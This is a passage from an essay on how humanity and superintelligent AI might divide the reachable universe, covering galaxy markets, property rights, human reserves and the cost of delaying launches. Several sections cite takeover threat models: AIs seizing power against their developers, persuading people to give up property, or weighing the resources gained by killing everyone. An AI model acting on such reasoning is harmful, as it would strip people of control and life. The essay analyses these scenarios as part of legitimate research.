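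If people divided only the Milky Way this way, a star would cost about $4,500 and the poorest group would average one star for every six people. Even that is an enormous amount of energy, but a reserve large enough for everyone on average can still leave the people who own least with much less than the average share.

The same wealth figure gives a rough price for a galaxy. If all 20 billion galaxies together were worth as much as everything people own now, each would cost $22,500, and a person with average wealth could afford two and a half. The price could be much lower, since most buyers would care more about a house on Earth than about a galaxy that no ship will reach for billions of years. But at 1 percent of that price, or $225, a few rich buyers could acquire most of these galaxies for less than they now hold in shares. People would probably come to see the sale as unjust, and a later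 government might cancel it, a risk that would keep the price low.

### The galaxy market in *AI 2040*

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues, describes how such a market might come about. In its scenario, which the project presents as a recommendation and not a forecast, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of it, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the team moved the division of space into an epilogue and a supplement because they worried that discussing which auction should divide up the galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington.

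In the epilogue, people receive claims to space resources that they can sell. Some prefer assets on Earth and sell their galaxies to the wealthy, so the distribution of wealth from before superintelligence carries over into space. The poorest people are still rich by present standards. The proposals also include a 10 percent share for people who behaved altruistically, and a gradual release in which 10 percent of resources are distributed immediately, another 10 percent after a century and another 10 percent after a millennium.

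Equal claims on everything would give each person about two galaxies, far more than an equal share of Bostrom's preserve. In *AI 2040*, people own most of the universe first and any large-scale optimization depends on what they choose to do, whereas Bostrom's AI optimizes the universe and leaves a little for people.

Allowing sales would let someone who wants a comfortable life on Earth trade with someone who wants distant galaxies, leaving both better off. But people might sell before they understand what they have. In the 1990s, Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many sold them cheaply, and within a few years a small group controlled much of the country's industry. People with access to superintelligent advice might bargain better. They would also be under less pressure to sell, since in Alexander's summary everyone receives $1.6 million a year by 2035.

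A ban on sales would prevent this kind of concentration, much as laws against selling organs or selling oneself into slavery stop people from making desperate bargains. It would also leave many galaxies with owners who had no use for them. Another option is to divide only nearby space at first. At the density of stars near the Sun, the region within 1,000 light-years holds about ten million stars, which would give each person some 2 × 10^23 watts. People could decide what to do with everything farther away after thinking harder about it.

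If people expect wealth held before superintelligence arrives to decide who owns the universe, they have a strong reason to get rich before then, and they might cut corners on safety to do so. If they knew everyone would get an equal share, that motive would be weaker, because getting richer wouldn't increase their share.

### Would anyone respect the claims?

All of this assumes that superintelligent machines will respect human property. In *On Owning Galaxies* (2026), Lermen argues that they probably won't. Property rights last only as long as someone with enough power enforces them, and a superintelligence would be more powerful than any court or government. The Aztecs had a lot of gold, but the Spanish had better weapons and took it. Even an AI that respected the letter of the law could persuade people to sign their property away.

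Lermen also considers a world with many AIs. They might respect one another's property, for the same reasons that countries often prefer treaties to war, but humans would not be part of the agreement. And an AI that cared about people would have no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth existed when it took over.

Alexander, whom the essay names as a possible believer in galaxy ownership, replied in the comments. He agrees that if AI is misaligned, nobody gets anything. But he thinks an aligned AI may be more like a very good employee than a moral reformer. It would follow its developer's published instructions, which include obeying the law, and governments would use its advice to get through the transition. Wealthy and powerful people would want to keep the existing order, and there would be little time to replace it, so property could survive by default.

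LawAI's *Liberalism Forever* (2026) argues more broadly for keeping institutions such as property rights through radical change. Karl Marx saw real dangers in industrialization, including falling wages and concentrated capital, and concluded that capitalism had to end. Instead, wages rose and political power spread more widely, which LawAI credits partly to the liberal institutions that had helped produce industrial growth. The comparison is encouraging but not close, because factory owners needed workers, which gave workers the power to strike and bargain. A superintelligent economy might not need people at all.

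Dwarkesh Patel and Philip Trammell argue that once robots can do all the work, nearly all income will go to the people who own robots. *Dos Capital* sets out the further assumptions needed for investors to end up owning galaxies as a result. Governments must never redistribute much. Property claims must hold indefinitely, however large they become. People must also keep control of their investments and manage them sensibly in a world full of much better minds. If all this holds, inequality grows without bound, and the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1, approaches 1. Each assumption may be plausible for a few decades, but a ship would take many billions of years to reach the far edge of the affectable universe.

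Lermen seems right that a title to a galaxy would not stop a hostile superintelligence, but the border of a reserve would not stop one either, so this is no reason to prefer a title or a reserve. Bostrom's preserve would survive because the AI wanted to keep it, whether or not anyone held a deed to it. Legal ownership matters mainly in the world Alexander describes, where machines obey the law or their owners.

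Even there, someone has to enforce the law across millions of light-years. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) develops a suggestion from the *AI 2040* supplement that every ship should carry a superintelligent guardian. If one galaxy conquered another, its neighbors might not learn of it for millions of years, so enforcement has to be local and preventive. The guardian would keep enough power in each new settlement to stop the settlement from seizing other people's stars, and would let no ship leave without a copy of itself. Forethought accepts that a flaw in the guardian's design could spread everywhere, and would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees that the guardian could enforce only a narrow set of rules.

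### Owners who keep their galaxies and owners who give them away

Humans could own the whole reachable universe while the protected human domain took up only a tiny share of it, because people can own galaxies without keeping them out of the optimized remainder. If someone receives two galaxies, lives on the light of one star and fills the rest with hedonium, only that star belongs to the human domain.

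If every person kept one star and gave up the rest, the domain would be about 10^-12 of reachable stars. But the result is very sensitive to people who give up nothing. If the stars were divided equally and one owner in ten kept their whole share, the domain would be at least 10 percent of reachable stars, no matter how much the other owners gave up. If the stars were divided by present wealth, the 1.5 percent of the population with more than a million dollars would own 47.5 percent of them and would decide whether to give them up.

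Owners who have all they can use might leave distant galaxies empty or keep them out of pride, even though they would lose nothing by giving them away. In a market, people whose wants level off would tend to sell their galaxies cheaply to people who value the billionth galaxy as much as the first. Some of these buyers would be altruists who wanted to create as much well-being as possible. Others would want a billion galaxies of their own descendants or followers. Nothing in the market itself favors the altruists, and the size of the human domain would depend on which group had more to spend.

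The two kinds of owner could also trade. In Forethought's example, a person on Earth agrees to run some hedonium if someone in Andromeda runs copies of him in return. From a distance, a computer full of hedonium would look much like one full of uploads, so neither could easily check that the other was keeping the agreement. If the owner in Andromeda cheated, the partner on Earth would keep running hedonium for about two million years before the news arrived. A guardian in each galaxy could monitor both sides.

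Forethought also suggests that the guardians might collect taxes for public goods, including resources for impartial moral purposes. This would guarantee a minimum size for the optimized remainder without relying on anyone's generosity. If humans owned the whole universe, a 60 percent tax would leave them as much as giving one galaxy to each person alive today. A 99.99 percent tax would reproduce Shulman and Bostrom's split. By the logarithmic formula, the 99.99 percent tax would reduce the average owner's benefit from their property by 12 percent. An owner who valued every galaxy equally would lose 99.99 percent of the benefit, and such owners might hold most of the galaxies after a few centuries of trading.

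## What is lost by leaving late

People could spend centuries arguing over how to tax or divide the galaxies, and meanwhile distant galaxies would pass out of reach and stars would burn fuel that nobody is using. Both losses are enormous in absolute terms but tiny as fractions of the total. A human domain would also take up a tiny fraction, so one can express its size as the number of years of delay that would cause an equal loss.

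### Galaxies that slip out of reach

The radius of the affectable universe, now 16.5 billion light-years, shrinks by about one light-year every year. When a sphere's radius shrinks by a small fraction, its volume shrinks by three times that fraction:

3 ÷ 16.5 billion ≈ 1 part in 5.5 billion per year

Ord gives the loss as about one part in 5 billion, or three galaxies a year. Three is an average, because galaxies leave in batches when a whole group or cluster crosses the boundary. The table applies his percentages for longer delays to 20 billion galaxies:

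| Delay | Share lost | Galaxies still within reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million years | 0.02% | 19.996 billion |
| 10 million years | 0.2% | 19.96 billion |
| 100 million years | 2% | 19.6 billion |
| 1 billion years | 20% | 16 billion |
| 10 billion years | 80% | 4 billion |
| 150 billion years | 99.9999997% | 55 |

The last 55 galaxies are the Local Group. The percentages are nearly the same for ships at any speed above 2 percent of light speed, since slower ships lose about the same fraction of a smaller sphere. The last row is the main exception, because ships at 2 percent of light speed could no longer leave the Local Group after about 80 billion years.

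Each year of delay puts three galaxies out of reach, or thousands of stars a second, but Ord (2020) argues in *The precipice* that the relative loss is what matters. A year's delay is worthwhile if it improves the ships' speed, the chance of surviving until launch, or the quality of what people achieve in each galaxy by one part in 5 billion. Speed is especially valuable because the number of reachable galaxies grows with its cube. Raising the average speed from 50 to 51 percent of light speed would put 6 percent more galaxies within reach, enough to make up for a delay of more than 300 million years.

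Humans lose more by waiting if other civilizations are expanding too. In the crowded case described earlier, rivals 1.65 billion light-years away start now. If everyone travels at almost the speed of light, each year that humans wait moves the eventual border half a light-year closer to home. The human territory would be only 825 million light-years in radius, so each year of delay would shrink it by one part in 550 million, ten times Ord's rate. The rivals would get those galaxies, so how bad the loss is depends on what they do with them.

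### Starlight that nobody uses

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom counted unused starlight in lives. He took the Virgo Supercluster, the large collection of galaxies that includes the Local Group, and assumed that it has 10^13 stars. At 10^25 uploads per star, it could run:

10^13 × 10^25 = 10^38 uploads at once

If each upload lives for a century, every century of delay means 10^38 fewer lives. A century has about 3 × 10^9 seconds, so the loss is about 3 × 10^28 lives per second, which Bostrom rounds to 10^29. At his lower figure of 10^10 biological people per star, the population would be 10^23 and the loss would be more than 10^13 lives per second.

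An estimate by Milan Ćirković was 100 million times higher than Bostrom's figure for uploads. It assumed that a civilization could make good use of all the order that the universe loses, and Bostrom set it aside because no known technology comes close to that. Bostrom's own estimate covers only one supercluster, which leaves out nearly all the reachable stars. He chose that limit partly because the larger the region, the more likely it is that someone else will have colonized part of it first.

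Reachable galaxies emit about 10^54 joules of starlight a year, a small fraction of what their stars will emit over their lives. If they contain 2.5 × 10^20 stars, the lower estimate and the one that best fits their brightness, the lifetime total is about 2 × 10^64 joules. A year's starlight is then one part in 18 billion of the total, about a third of the yearly loss from receding galaxies. With 10^22 stars, the fraction would be 40 times smaller.

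The loss from unused starlight would be smaller still if an AI could drop burned-out stars into black holes, which would release at least 57 times as much energy as the stars ever gave off as light. A year of unused starlight would then be a loss of about one part in a trillion. Ord makes the same point, but notes that the engineering would be difficult. Better engineering would not reduce the loss from receding galaxies, because they take their mass with them. For an advanced AI, almost all of the loss from delay therefore comes from losing galaxies.

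### Shares measured in years

To find the delay that would cost an AI as much as a given reserve, multiply the reserve's share by 5 billion years:

| Reserve | Share | Delay with the same cost |
|---|---|---|
| The Sun, by starlight | 10^-20 | 2 thousandths of a second |
| One average star per person | 10^-12 | 2 days |
| One average galaxy | 5 × 10^-11 | 4 months |
| The Milky Way, by starlight | 10^-9 | 5 years |
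| The Local Group, by starlight | 3 × 10^-9 | 15 years |
| 0.01 percent of everything | 10^-4 | 500,000 years |
| One average galaxy per person | 40 percent | Almost 3 billion years |

The figure for one galaxy uses Ord's three galaxies a year. The last row allows for the yearly loss changing as the sphere shrinks.

An AI that left five years late would lose about as much as one that left on time but did not use the Milky Way. So anyone who would accept a five-year pause to check the AI's design has little reason to object that Bostrom's preserve gives up too much. The preserve is arguably the better choice. If its inhabitants decided in a billion years that they no longer needed it, the AI could still use most of its mass, but it could never reach a galaxy that had crossed the boundary.

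Bostrom used the small yearly loss to argue that whether colonization happens at all matters far more than how soon technological progress allows it, even though each second of delay loses 10^29 lives. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people can realistically change the date of colonization by years or decades. He concludes that, for a utilitarian, reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. He defines existential risk as the risk of extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of potential.

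He doesn't show the arithmetic, but 10 million years is 1 percent of a billion. At Ord's rate, losing the same percentage point would take about 50 million years. The difference doesn't matter in practice, since nobody is proposing to wait even one million years.

The same exchange rate applies to reserves. Baum and Owe argued that a reserve could prevent a war over what to do with the cosmos. If keeping the Milky Way for people lowered the risk of losing everything by more than one in a billion, even an AI that cared only about total expected moral value should favor keeping it for them. For a human share of 0.01 percent, the reduction would have to exceed one in 10,000, which is demanding but not absurd.

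All of this assumes that value counts the same whenever it occurs. Bostrom allows for some discounting of the future, but even a modest rate would overturn the case for the preserve. At 1 percent a year, a benefit 1,000 years away is worth about 1/23,000 of the same benefit today, and galaxies billions of years away are worth practically nothing. Nearly everything that an AI discounting at this rate valued would be in the Solar System and around nearby stars, so reserving the Milky Way for humans would deprive it of almost all of that value.

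How much is lost by a year's delay also depends on what ends the project. In *On the value of advancing progress*, Ord (2024) shows that the case for getting everything done sooner is extremely sensitive to whether the end comes sooner too. If an outside event ends civilization on a fixed date, starting a year late means one year less. But if an AI stops only when it has used up its energy, it also finishes later and loses only the galaxies and starlight it missed by starting late.

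People alive now have much more to lose from delay than a patient AI does. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75 percent of the population, while 0.00000002 percent of the reachable galaxies are lost. Bostrom accepts that someone who cares only about existing people should balance speed against safety, whereas a total utilitarian should always choose safety when the two conflict. But dying people mostly need medicine, which they could have decades or centuries before any ship left for another galaxy.

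### What a launch takes from the Solar System

Protecting the human domain could itself delay the ships if they need something from inside it. In the plan that Armstrong and Sandberg describe, they mainly need Mercury. Machines start with one square kilometer of solar panels on the planet's surface. They use a tenth of the power to launch material into space and most of the rest to process it. Five years later, that material is in orbit as new solar collectors, which send power back for more mining. Each round speeds up the next, so the whole planet is gone in 31 years, with most of the mass leaving in the last four.

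The probes need very little material. The fusion version of the plan sends 1.5 billion probes of 15 tons each, two for every galaxy within range. Together they weigh about as much as a cube of rock two kilometers on each side.

The AI would not need all of Mercury either. Launching the fusion probes takes six hours of the Sun's output, so a swarm that collected a thousandth of the Sun's light could power the launches in about eight months. The AI could easily place the collectors where they wouldn't block Earth's sunlight. Armstrong and Sandberg say that sending probes to clusters and spreading out from there could cut the energy needed by a further factor of 100 or 1,000.

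Critics of interstellar travel doubt that ships can go so fast. *There's No Place Like Home (in Our Own Solar System)* (2020) restates two standard objections to "world ships" that carry thousands of settlers. The propellant they need rises exponentially with speed, and at high speed they would eventually hit dust or a small meteoroid. A fixed launcher removes the need for propellant at departure, but a ship would still need it to stop. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, stopping a 30-gram machine from 99 percent of light speed with a fission rocket would take 3 × 10^27 kilograms of propellant, more than the mass of Jupiter. Stopping it from half the speed of light would take 31 tons.

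The 31 tons assume that the rocket captures 90 percent of the energy that fission releases. At 50 percent, close to what the paper says present reactor designs could reach, the same formula gives about 3,400 tons, roughly a hundred times as much. About two days of the Sun's output would still power every launch.

Dust is the more serious problem. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate how many probes to send so that one arrives:

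R = exp(dAρ)

Here d is the distance, A the area of the probe's front, and ρ the number of dangerous particles per unit volume. At 99 percent of light speed, R is about 31. Ten times as much dust would raise R to the tenth power, or 7 × 10^14 probes per galaxy. Launching them all would take the Sun's whole output for almost 5 billion years.

Armstrong and Sandberg say that this much dust would make it hard to get beyond the Local Group, but their formula suggests less difficulty for slower probes. At 80 percent of light speed, R is below 2, so ten times the dust would raise it to about 1,000 at most. The launches would then use around four months of sunlight. On these assumptions, more dust would mean using slower probes and reaching fewer galaxies, but still hundreds of millions of them.

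Their assumption that the probe has a front of one square centimeter and unfolds to brake is harder to accept. At the density of water, a 15-ton probe that thin would be 150 kilometers long. Making the area of the front ten times larger has the same effect as ten times the dust, and a probe a meter across would have almost no chance without shielding.

*Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026), an essay by a non-physicist, describes a heavier probe that looks more believable. A one-ton payload travels behind 10 to 50 tons of shielding and other equipment, in a needle less than a meter across. Lasers give approaching dust an electric charge so that magnets can push it aside. The probe also carries a small factory to repair itself, because its electronics have to work for billions of years. Nobody knows how to build anything that lasts that long. The essay assumes that many probes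 would fail, so its plan is to send 100 to 1,000 to each galaxy, or up to about a trillion in all.

A trillion 50-ton probes at 90 percent of light speed would carry about 4,000 times as much energy as all the fusion probes in the older plan. The essay's estimate is that launching them would take 0.1 percent of the Sun's output for a few thousand years. If that means 3,000 years, the average probe leaves 1,500 years late, and the AI loses about 3 × 10^-7 of the reachable galaxies. With the Sun's whole output, the launches would take three years and the loss would be 3 × 10^-10. The difference is 300 times the Milky Way's share of starlight. If probes have to be this heavy, an AI would gain more from using the Sun's whole output for three years than from getting the whole Milky Way.

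An AI with access to other stars would have a better option than taking the Sun. It could send ships to the thousand or so stars within 40 light-years and launch from all of them. At half the speed of light, the ships would arrive within 80 years. Even in Armstrong and Sandberg's heaviest case, a 500-ton machine with fusion brakes, the launches would then need about 30 years of starlight instead of 11,400. Including the time to build the collectors, this would take about 150 years and lose 3 × 10^-8 of the reachable universe. It works only if those stars are outside the human domain or humans let the AI use them for a while.

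### Closing the reserve to launches

Leaving Earth livable would slow the AI down a little, because the fastest possible industrial growth would wreck the planet. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that the delay would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year. That estimate is for AIs that seize power against their developers' wishes, but the delay would be much the same for a well-meaning AI. A comment on *But why would the AI kill us?* also suggests a delay of "more like a month than a year", and puts the resources an AI could gain by killing everyone at between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion.

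These are guesses about an industry that doesn't exist, but they are at least consistent with Ord's rate, at which a month's delay loses 2 × 10^-11 of the reachable universe and a year's delay loses 2 × 10^-10. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* warns that the loss could be much larger if several AIs were racing to expand and could not agree to slow down together, because any AI that stopped to protect people might lose a substantial part of its resources to the others.

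A stricter rule would bar the AI from using the Sun or planets. It would have to send a ship to Alpha Centauri, 4.3 light-years away, and build its launchers there. At half the speed of light, the trip would take about nine years, and the delay would put 2 × 10^-9 of the reachable galaxies out of reach. That is twice the Milky Way's share of starlight, and about 200 billion times the Solar System's share. For a reserve this small, nearly all the loss comes from the ban on launches. If light probes work, the AI would lose less than a tenth as much if it could use a thousandth of the Sun's output for eight months.

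People might still have good reasons to refuse. At 80 percent of light speed, one of Armstrong and Sandberg's 15-ton probes carries as much energy as 200,000 megatons of TNT, so a launcher that can reach other galaxies could also devastate Earth. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* calls the beam from a laser launcher a massive hazard to anything else in the Solar System. Moving the launchers to Alpha Centauri would keep accidents farther away but would do little to protect against an AI that meant harm.

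Closing the whole Milky Way would put far more galaxies out of reach. Apart from the first ship out, every launch would have to start from another galaxy. One of the nearest is the Large Magellanic Cloud, a small satellite of the Milky Way about 160,000 light-years away. Getting there takes at least 160,000 years, and that delay would lose 3 × 10^-5 of the reachable galaxies. At half the speed of light, the loss would double. Even the smaller loss is 30,000 times the Milky Way's share of starlight. Bostrom's preserve would still take less than 0.01 percent, but the often-repeated figure of one galaxy in billions would be far too low.

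Some of that delay may be unavoidable even without a reserve. Armstrong and Sandberg think it may be impossible to launch directly from the Sun, because the space between stars is much dustier than the space between galaxies. They suggest staging points a few thousand parsecs outside the galaxy, where a parsec is 3.26 light-years. Ships near the speed of light would take about 10,000 years to get there, and that delay would lose 2 × 10^-6 of the reachable universe. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* proposes sending the first wave from the Sun anyway and accepting heavy losses, perhaps using lasers to clear a path through the dust. Later probes could leave from stations above and below the galaxy, and so also reach the parts of the sky that the Milky Way's disc blocks. If people let the AI build those stations just outside their border and send ships out through the reserve, reserving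 the galaxy would add little or nothing to the delay caused by dust.

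## When a small share of resources is a small loss of value

Keeping the Milky Way for humans takes about a billionth of the reachable starlight. People then give up only about a billionth of the achievable good if each galaxy contributes separately to total value and a unit of resources can produce the same value anywhere. Bostrom also has to assume that moral loss should be measured as a fraction, which Häggström denies.

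### The loss formula

Count all reachable resources as 1, and suppose that each unit yields a value of 1 in the optimized remainder. The human domain has a share s and yields an average of e per unit. Optimizing everything produces 1, and keeping the domain produces (1 − s) + se, so:

fractional loss = 1 − (1 − s) − se = s(1 − e)

Measuring a loss as a fraction of value requires a zero point. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) sets extinction at 0 and the best future that humanity could realistically achieve at 1, and values the futures in between by comparing them with gambles. A future is worth 0.9 if it is as good as a 90 percent chance of the best future and a 10 percent chance of extinction. On that scale, if keeping the preserve loses 10^-9 of the value, the resulting future is as good as full optimization with a one-in-a-billion risk of extinction.

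In Bostrom's example, e is almost 0 because hedonium produces far more pleasure per watt than a person does, and because 8 billion people would leave most of the galaxy unused. At 10 kilowatts each, they would use 2 × 10^-24 of the Milky Way's starlight. Even if they produced as much good per watt as hedonium could, e for the whole galaxy would be at most 2 × 10^-24, and the loss would equal the share of resources.

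To bring e near 1, people would have to fill the galaxy with something like 10^36 uploads, all getting nearly as much value from their power as anything could. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that ordinary flourishing comes close to that. They expect the best uses of resources to be far better than almost all others, as the best experiences seem to be. In one survey they cite, more than half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love. He was probably exaggerating, and human brains are only a small sample of possible minds, but the survey and his remark both suggest that the best possible experiences are far better than ordinary ones. If so, even a galaxy of happy uploads might have an e well below 1.

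All of this assumes the optimizer's standard of value. *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* (2026) contrasts a "humanity forever" view, on which a future run by AI successors might contain nothing people now care about, with the view that a great future has to be radically different from humanity. Someone with the first view could think e is far above 1, which would make s(1 − e) negative and the preserve a gain.

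Baum and Owe consider the possibility that preserving a place has value of its own, and that Earth is the only place where this value exceeds what optimization could add. A reserve around Earth would then be part of the best possible arrangement.

People could also make e negative. Forethought's *Better Futures* (2025) suggests that the suffering of farmed animals, tens of billions of them a year, may outweigh most or all of the gains in human well-being so far. A galaxy with similar farming might be worse than an empty one. The table shows how much value would be lost in that case.

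| Value per unit in the human domain (e) | Loss if the domain is the Milky Way | Loss if the domain is 0.01 percent of everything |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10^-10 | 10^-5 |
| 0 | 10^-9 | 10^-4 |
| −1 | 2 × 10^-9 | 2 × 10^-4 |
| −1,000 | 10^-6 | 10 percent |
| −10,000 | 10^-5 | 100 percent |

If the worst use of a star is only as bad as the best use is good, the loss is at most twice the human domain's share of resources. Many people think suffering counts for more than that. If the worst use could be 10,000 times as bad as the best use is good, a human domain as large as the one in Shulman and Bostrom's split could cancel everything good in the other 99.99 percent. A domain limited to the Milky Way would still be too small to do so.

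### Häggström's objection

Häggström does not dispute this arithmetic, but he thinks it is irrelevant. He imagines Bostrom writing the last lines of the superintelligence's program and choosing between a universe made entirely of hedonium and one that is the same except that humans keep the Milky Way. Bostrom's choice affects only the Milky Way, so the other galaxies cannot count for or against either option.

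In that galaxy he might be choosing 10^24 beings who thrive for trillions of years over 10^45 who would be even happier for about as long. Häggström asks whether this would be far worse than any other immoral act ever committed on Earth, and how anyone who did it could claim to place great weight on morality. In a footnote he compares the appeal to fractions with excusing a murder because more than 7 billion other people are still alive.

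The numbers are only illustrative. At 40 watts each, the Milky Way could run about 10^36 uploads, so for it to run 10^45 beings, each would have to use a billionth of that power. But even if the galaxy could run 10^36, the preserve would hold only a trillionth as many beings, and the objection would be just as strong.

It also relies on an assumption that Bostrom needs himself. Call the value of optimizing everything V. If value adds up across regions, the absolute loss is:

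absolute loss = s(1 − e)V

Doubling the number of reachable galaxies halves the preserve's share s and doubles the total value V, so the absolute loss stays the same. Keeping the Milky Way as a preserve therefore wastes as much value with 20 billion other galaxies as it would with none. Anyone who defends the preserve by pointing to the other galaxies has to explain why they affect whether the loss is acceptable, and the additive theory that makes the fraction so small gives no reason why they would.

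The comparison with murder is weaker, because a murder victim already exists and has a claim to go on living, while the beings who would have filled the Milky Way never come into existence. The all-hedonium option, however, kills 8 billion people. Anyone who thinks that killing someone is worse than failing to create someone could therefore use the same comparison to argue against Häggström. But the hedonistic theory in Bostrom's example doesn't make that distinction, so this answer works only for people who reject the theory.

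Häggström shares Bostrom's preference for the preserve and does not recommend hedonium. He admits that he too might be tempted by the argument from fractions if he had to choose. He objects only to calling the choice consistent with giving morality great weight.

### Great weight without absolute weight

Bostrom could answer that how much weight people give to morality depends on how they trade it against everything else, and that one wrong act is not enough to show this. Suppose someone with $5 trillion gives away all but $5,000, which would have saved a child's life. She has kept a billionth of her money, the same fraction as the Milky Way's share of starlight. She has done wrong on a theory that permits only the best action, but few people would say that she cares little about morality.

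This seems right about the donor, but on this view keeping the money was still wrong, and no less wrong because she gave away so much else. The comparison is also too favorable to Bostrom. The donor could have spent her trillions on herself, whereas most people would have little use for a second galaxy, so they would lose very little by giving up the other 20 billion. The size of the giver's sacrifice is better evidence of moral commitment than the fraction given. By that test, someone who chooses the preserve gives morality enough weight to hand over what people can easily spare, but not their lives. That is still a good deal more than most people do now, though perhaps less than "great weight" suggests.

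### When fractions are the right measure

Fractions are clearly the right measure when comparing shares of the same total, as when Bostrom weighs delay against existential risk. Both losses are multiples of the total value, V, so V cancels out and the comparison doesn't depend on how many lives V contains.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) describes a hypothetical society in which most people have common-sense values and a minority are total utilitarians. If they agree that the majority will make the Milky Way a utopia and the minority will take every other galaxy, both groups get very nearly the best future they could hope for. As with Shulman and Bostrom's split, even utilitarians who would probably win everything by force should prefer the deal.

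Admittedly, this makes the preserve a concession that utilitarians make in exchange for cooperation. In Häggström's story, Bostrom already controls the program and has nobody to bargain with, so he has no reason to make that concession.

The bargain also takes so few resources only because one side is easy to satisfy. If both sides valued every galaxy equally, neither could gain much by trading. Forethought gives the example of two groups who agree that worship is important but worship different gods, and so want the same resources for incompatible purposes. The timing of the deal may also matter. People who still lack comforts might settle for those, but once they are very rich, they could mostly want things they value in proportion to quantity, and they would be much harder to satisfy.

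Threats could cause a far greater loss of value than the preserve. Someone indifferent to animals could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless people who care hand over resources. If people used a billionth of reachable resources to carry out such threats, and did as much harm per unit of resources as hedonium does good, the loss would be twice the loss from reserving the Milky Way.

### Weighing several moral theories

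Someone who is unsure which moral theory is true might treat the theories like parties to a bargain. Suppose they are 99 percent confident in hedonistic utilitarianism and give 1 percent to a theory on which human survival is nearly all that matters. If both theories score extinction as 0 and the best possible future as 1, creating the preserve lowers the score by a billionth on the first theory and raises it by almost 1 on the second. The expected gain is about ten million times the expected loss.

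That scoring assumes that the stakes are equal on both theories, which Moorhouse and MacAskill find hard to believe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realize that the affectable universe was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. Anyone who scored theories this way would then have had to give utilitarianism less than a billionth of its previous weight in decisions about a fixed number of lives, simply because there was more for utilitarians to care about. This is Häggström's complaint in another form, since a larger universe makes the same loss count for less.

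The opposite method is to give each life the same value under every theory. With Häggström's numbers, the preserve then has a 99 percent chance of losing 10^45 lives and a 1 percent chance of saving 10^24, so its expected loss is about 10^23 times its expected gain. The choice of scale can therefore change the result by 30 orders of magnitude, enough to reverse the answer.

Moorhouse and MacAskill find similar reversals in a less exotic choice. A cautious plan offers a 90 percent chance of a pleasant but limited utopia, a 5 percent chance of extinction and a 5 percent chance of the best possible future. An ambitious plan offers a 70 percent chance of the best future, a 20 percent chance of extinction and a 10 percent chance of a dystopia. Scoring every theory on a scale from extinction to the best future strongly favors the cautious plan, whereas comparing theories in pairs, by looking for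 outcomes on which they seem to agree, strongly favors the ambitious one. Equalizing how widely each theory's scores vary puts the cautious plan only slightly ahead.

They draw few firm conclusions, but they think the more plausible methods give theories without an upper limit on value more influence than theories with one, at least when every option is better than extinction. If so, moral uncertainty supports the preserve less strongly than the first calculation suggests. It may still support the preserve, because many people think killing 8 billion people is wrong for reasons that no number of extra lives could outweigh.

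### Wei Dai's trade between possible universes

If the Milky Way is negligible because it is a billionth of the reachable universe, the reachable universe might also be negligible as a fraction of something larger. Wei Dai, who writes about decision theory, made a similar argument in 2014. People once thought the universe might support unlimited computation, but the current best guess is a finite amount, about 10^120 operations.

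Dai imagines two people making a deal before anyone knows whether the universe is small or vastly larger. Tom is a total utilitarian, and Eve mostly cares about herself in the near future. They agree that Tom will give Eve his whole fortune of $1 million if the universe is small, and Eve will give Tom $100,000 if it is vastly larger. Tom gladly accepts these seemingly bad terms because a dollar could do so much more good in the large universe, and Eve comes out ahead on average.

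Tom and Eve could also be two sides of one person's morality. Bostrom and Ord proposed treating moral uncertainty as a parliament, in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. Utilitarian delegates would have traded their votes in small universes for votes in large ones. Since ours seems to be small, they would have few votes here, and the other delegates could reserve far more than one galaxy for people.

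Nobody made this trade, however, so to be bound by it a person has to follow the policy they would have chosen before learning the facts, an approach called updateless decision theory. Dai found the conclusion counterintuitive, still cared about wasted resources in this universe, and was unsure how the theory would apply to humans. It is also doubtful that people could keep the other half of the bargain, because someone who discovered that the universe was enormous might be unable to sacrifice much more than they do now.

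Wei Dai (2018), in *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, accepts that a total utilitarian may reject the argument, and suggests looking for sources of value much greater than anything available in this universe. That seems the more natural response to a vast multiverse. But the size of any fractional loss depends heavily on which total is used. Baum and Owe mention the extreme case, that the future might contain infinite value. Adding or removing a galaxy would then leave the total infinite, so the fraction would have no meaning.

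### If value needs a connected project

Unlike hedonium, a shared culture or a single enormous mind needs its parts to stay in contact. Sandberg and colleagues point out that a civilization with such a goal would gain little from settling anything beyond the largest galaxy cluster it could reach, because the expansion of the universe eventually cuts clusters off from each other.

The relevant total is then much smaller than 20 billion galaxies. *Securing Fuel for Our Frigid Cosmic Future* (Loeb, 2018) suggests that advanced civilizations would migrate to a rich galaxy cluster, which it estimates contains as much matter as a thousand Milky Ways. The Milky Way is a tenth of a percent of such a cluster, which is a million times the Milky Way's share of reachable starlight.

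The Milky Way is not in a rich cluster. An AI could move its project to the Virgo cluster or a bigger one, and reserving our galaxy for people would then take nothing from the project. If the AI could not leave the Local Group, reserving the galaxy would take away about 40 percent of the starlight available to it. It seems unlikely that the AI would be unable to leave, since even ships travelling at 0.3 percent of light speed could reach Virgo.

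An AI might also bring stars to its cluster. *Life Versus Dark Energy* (Hooper 2018) proposes that a civilization could build Dyson spheres around distant stars and use their energy to push them toward its center before cosmic expansion carries them away. If an AI could add the Milky Way's stars to a cluster of a thousand Milky Ways, but could not collect much else, reserving those stars for humans would reduce its resources by about 0.1 percent.

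The more it could collect from elsewhere, the less our galaxy would matter. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a supercluster might gather about 12,000 times its own mass, ignoring the time needed to travel out and fetch it. Ord counts 2 billion galaxies within range of a round trip, which sets the upper limit. The Milky Way would supply about 10^-8 of their starlight.

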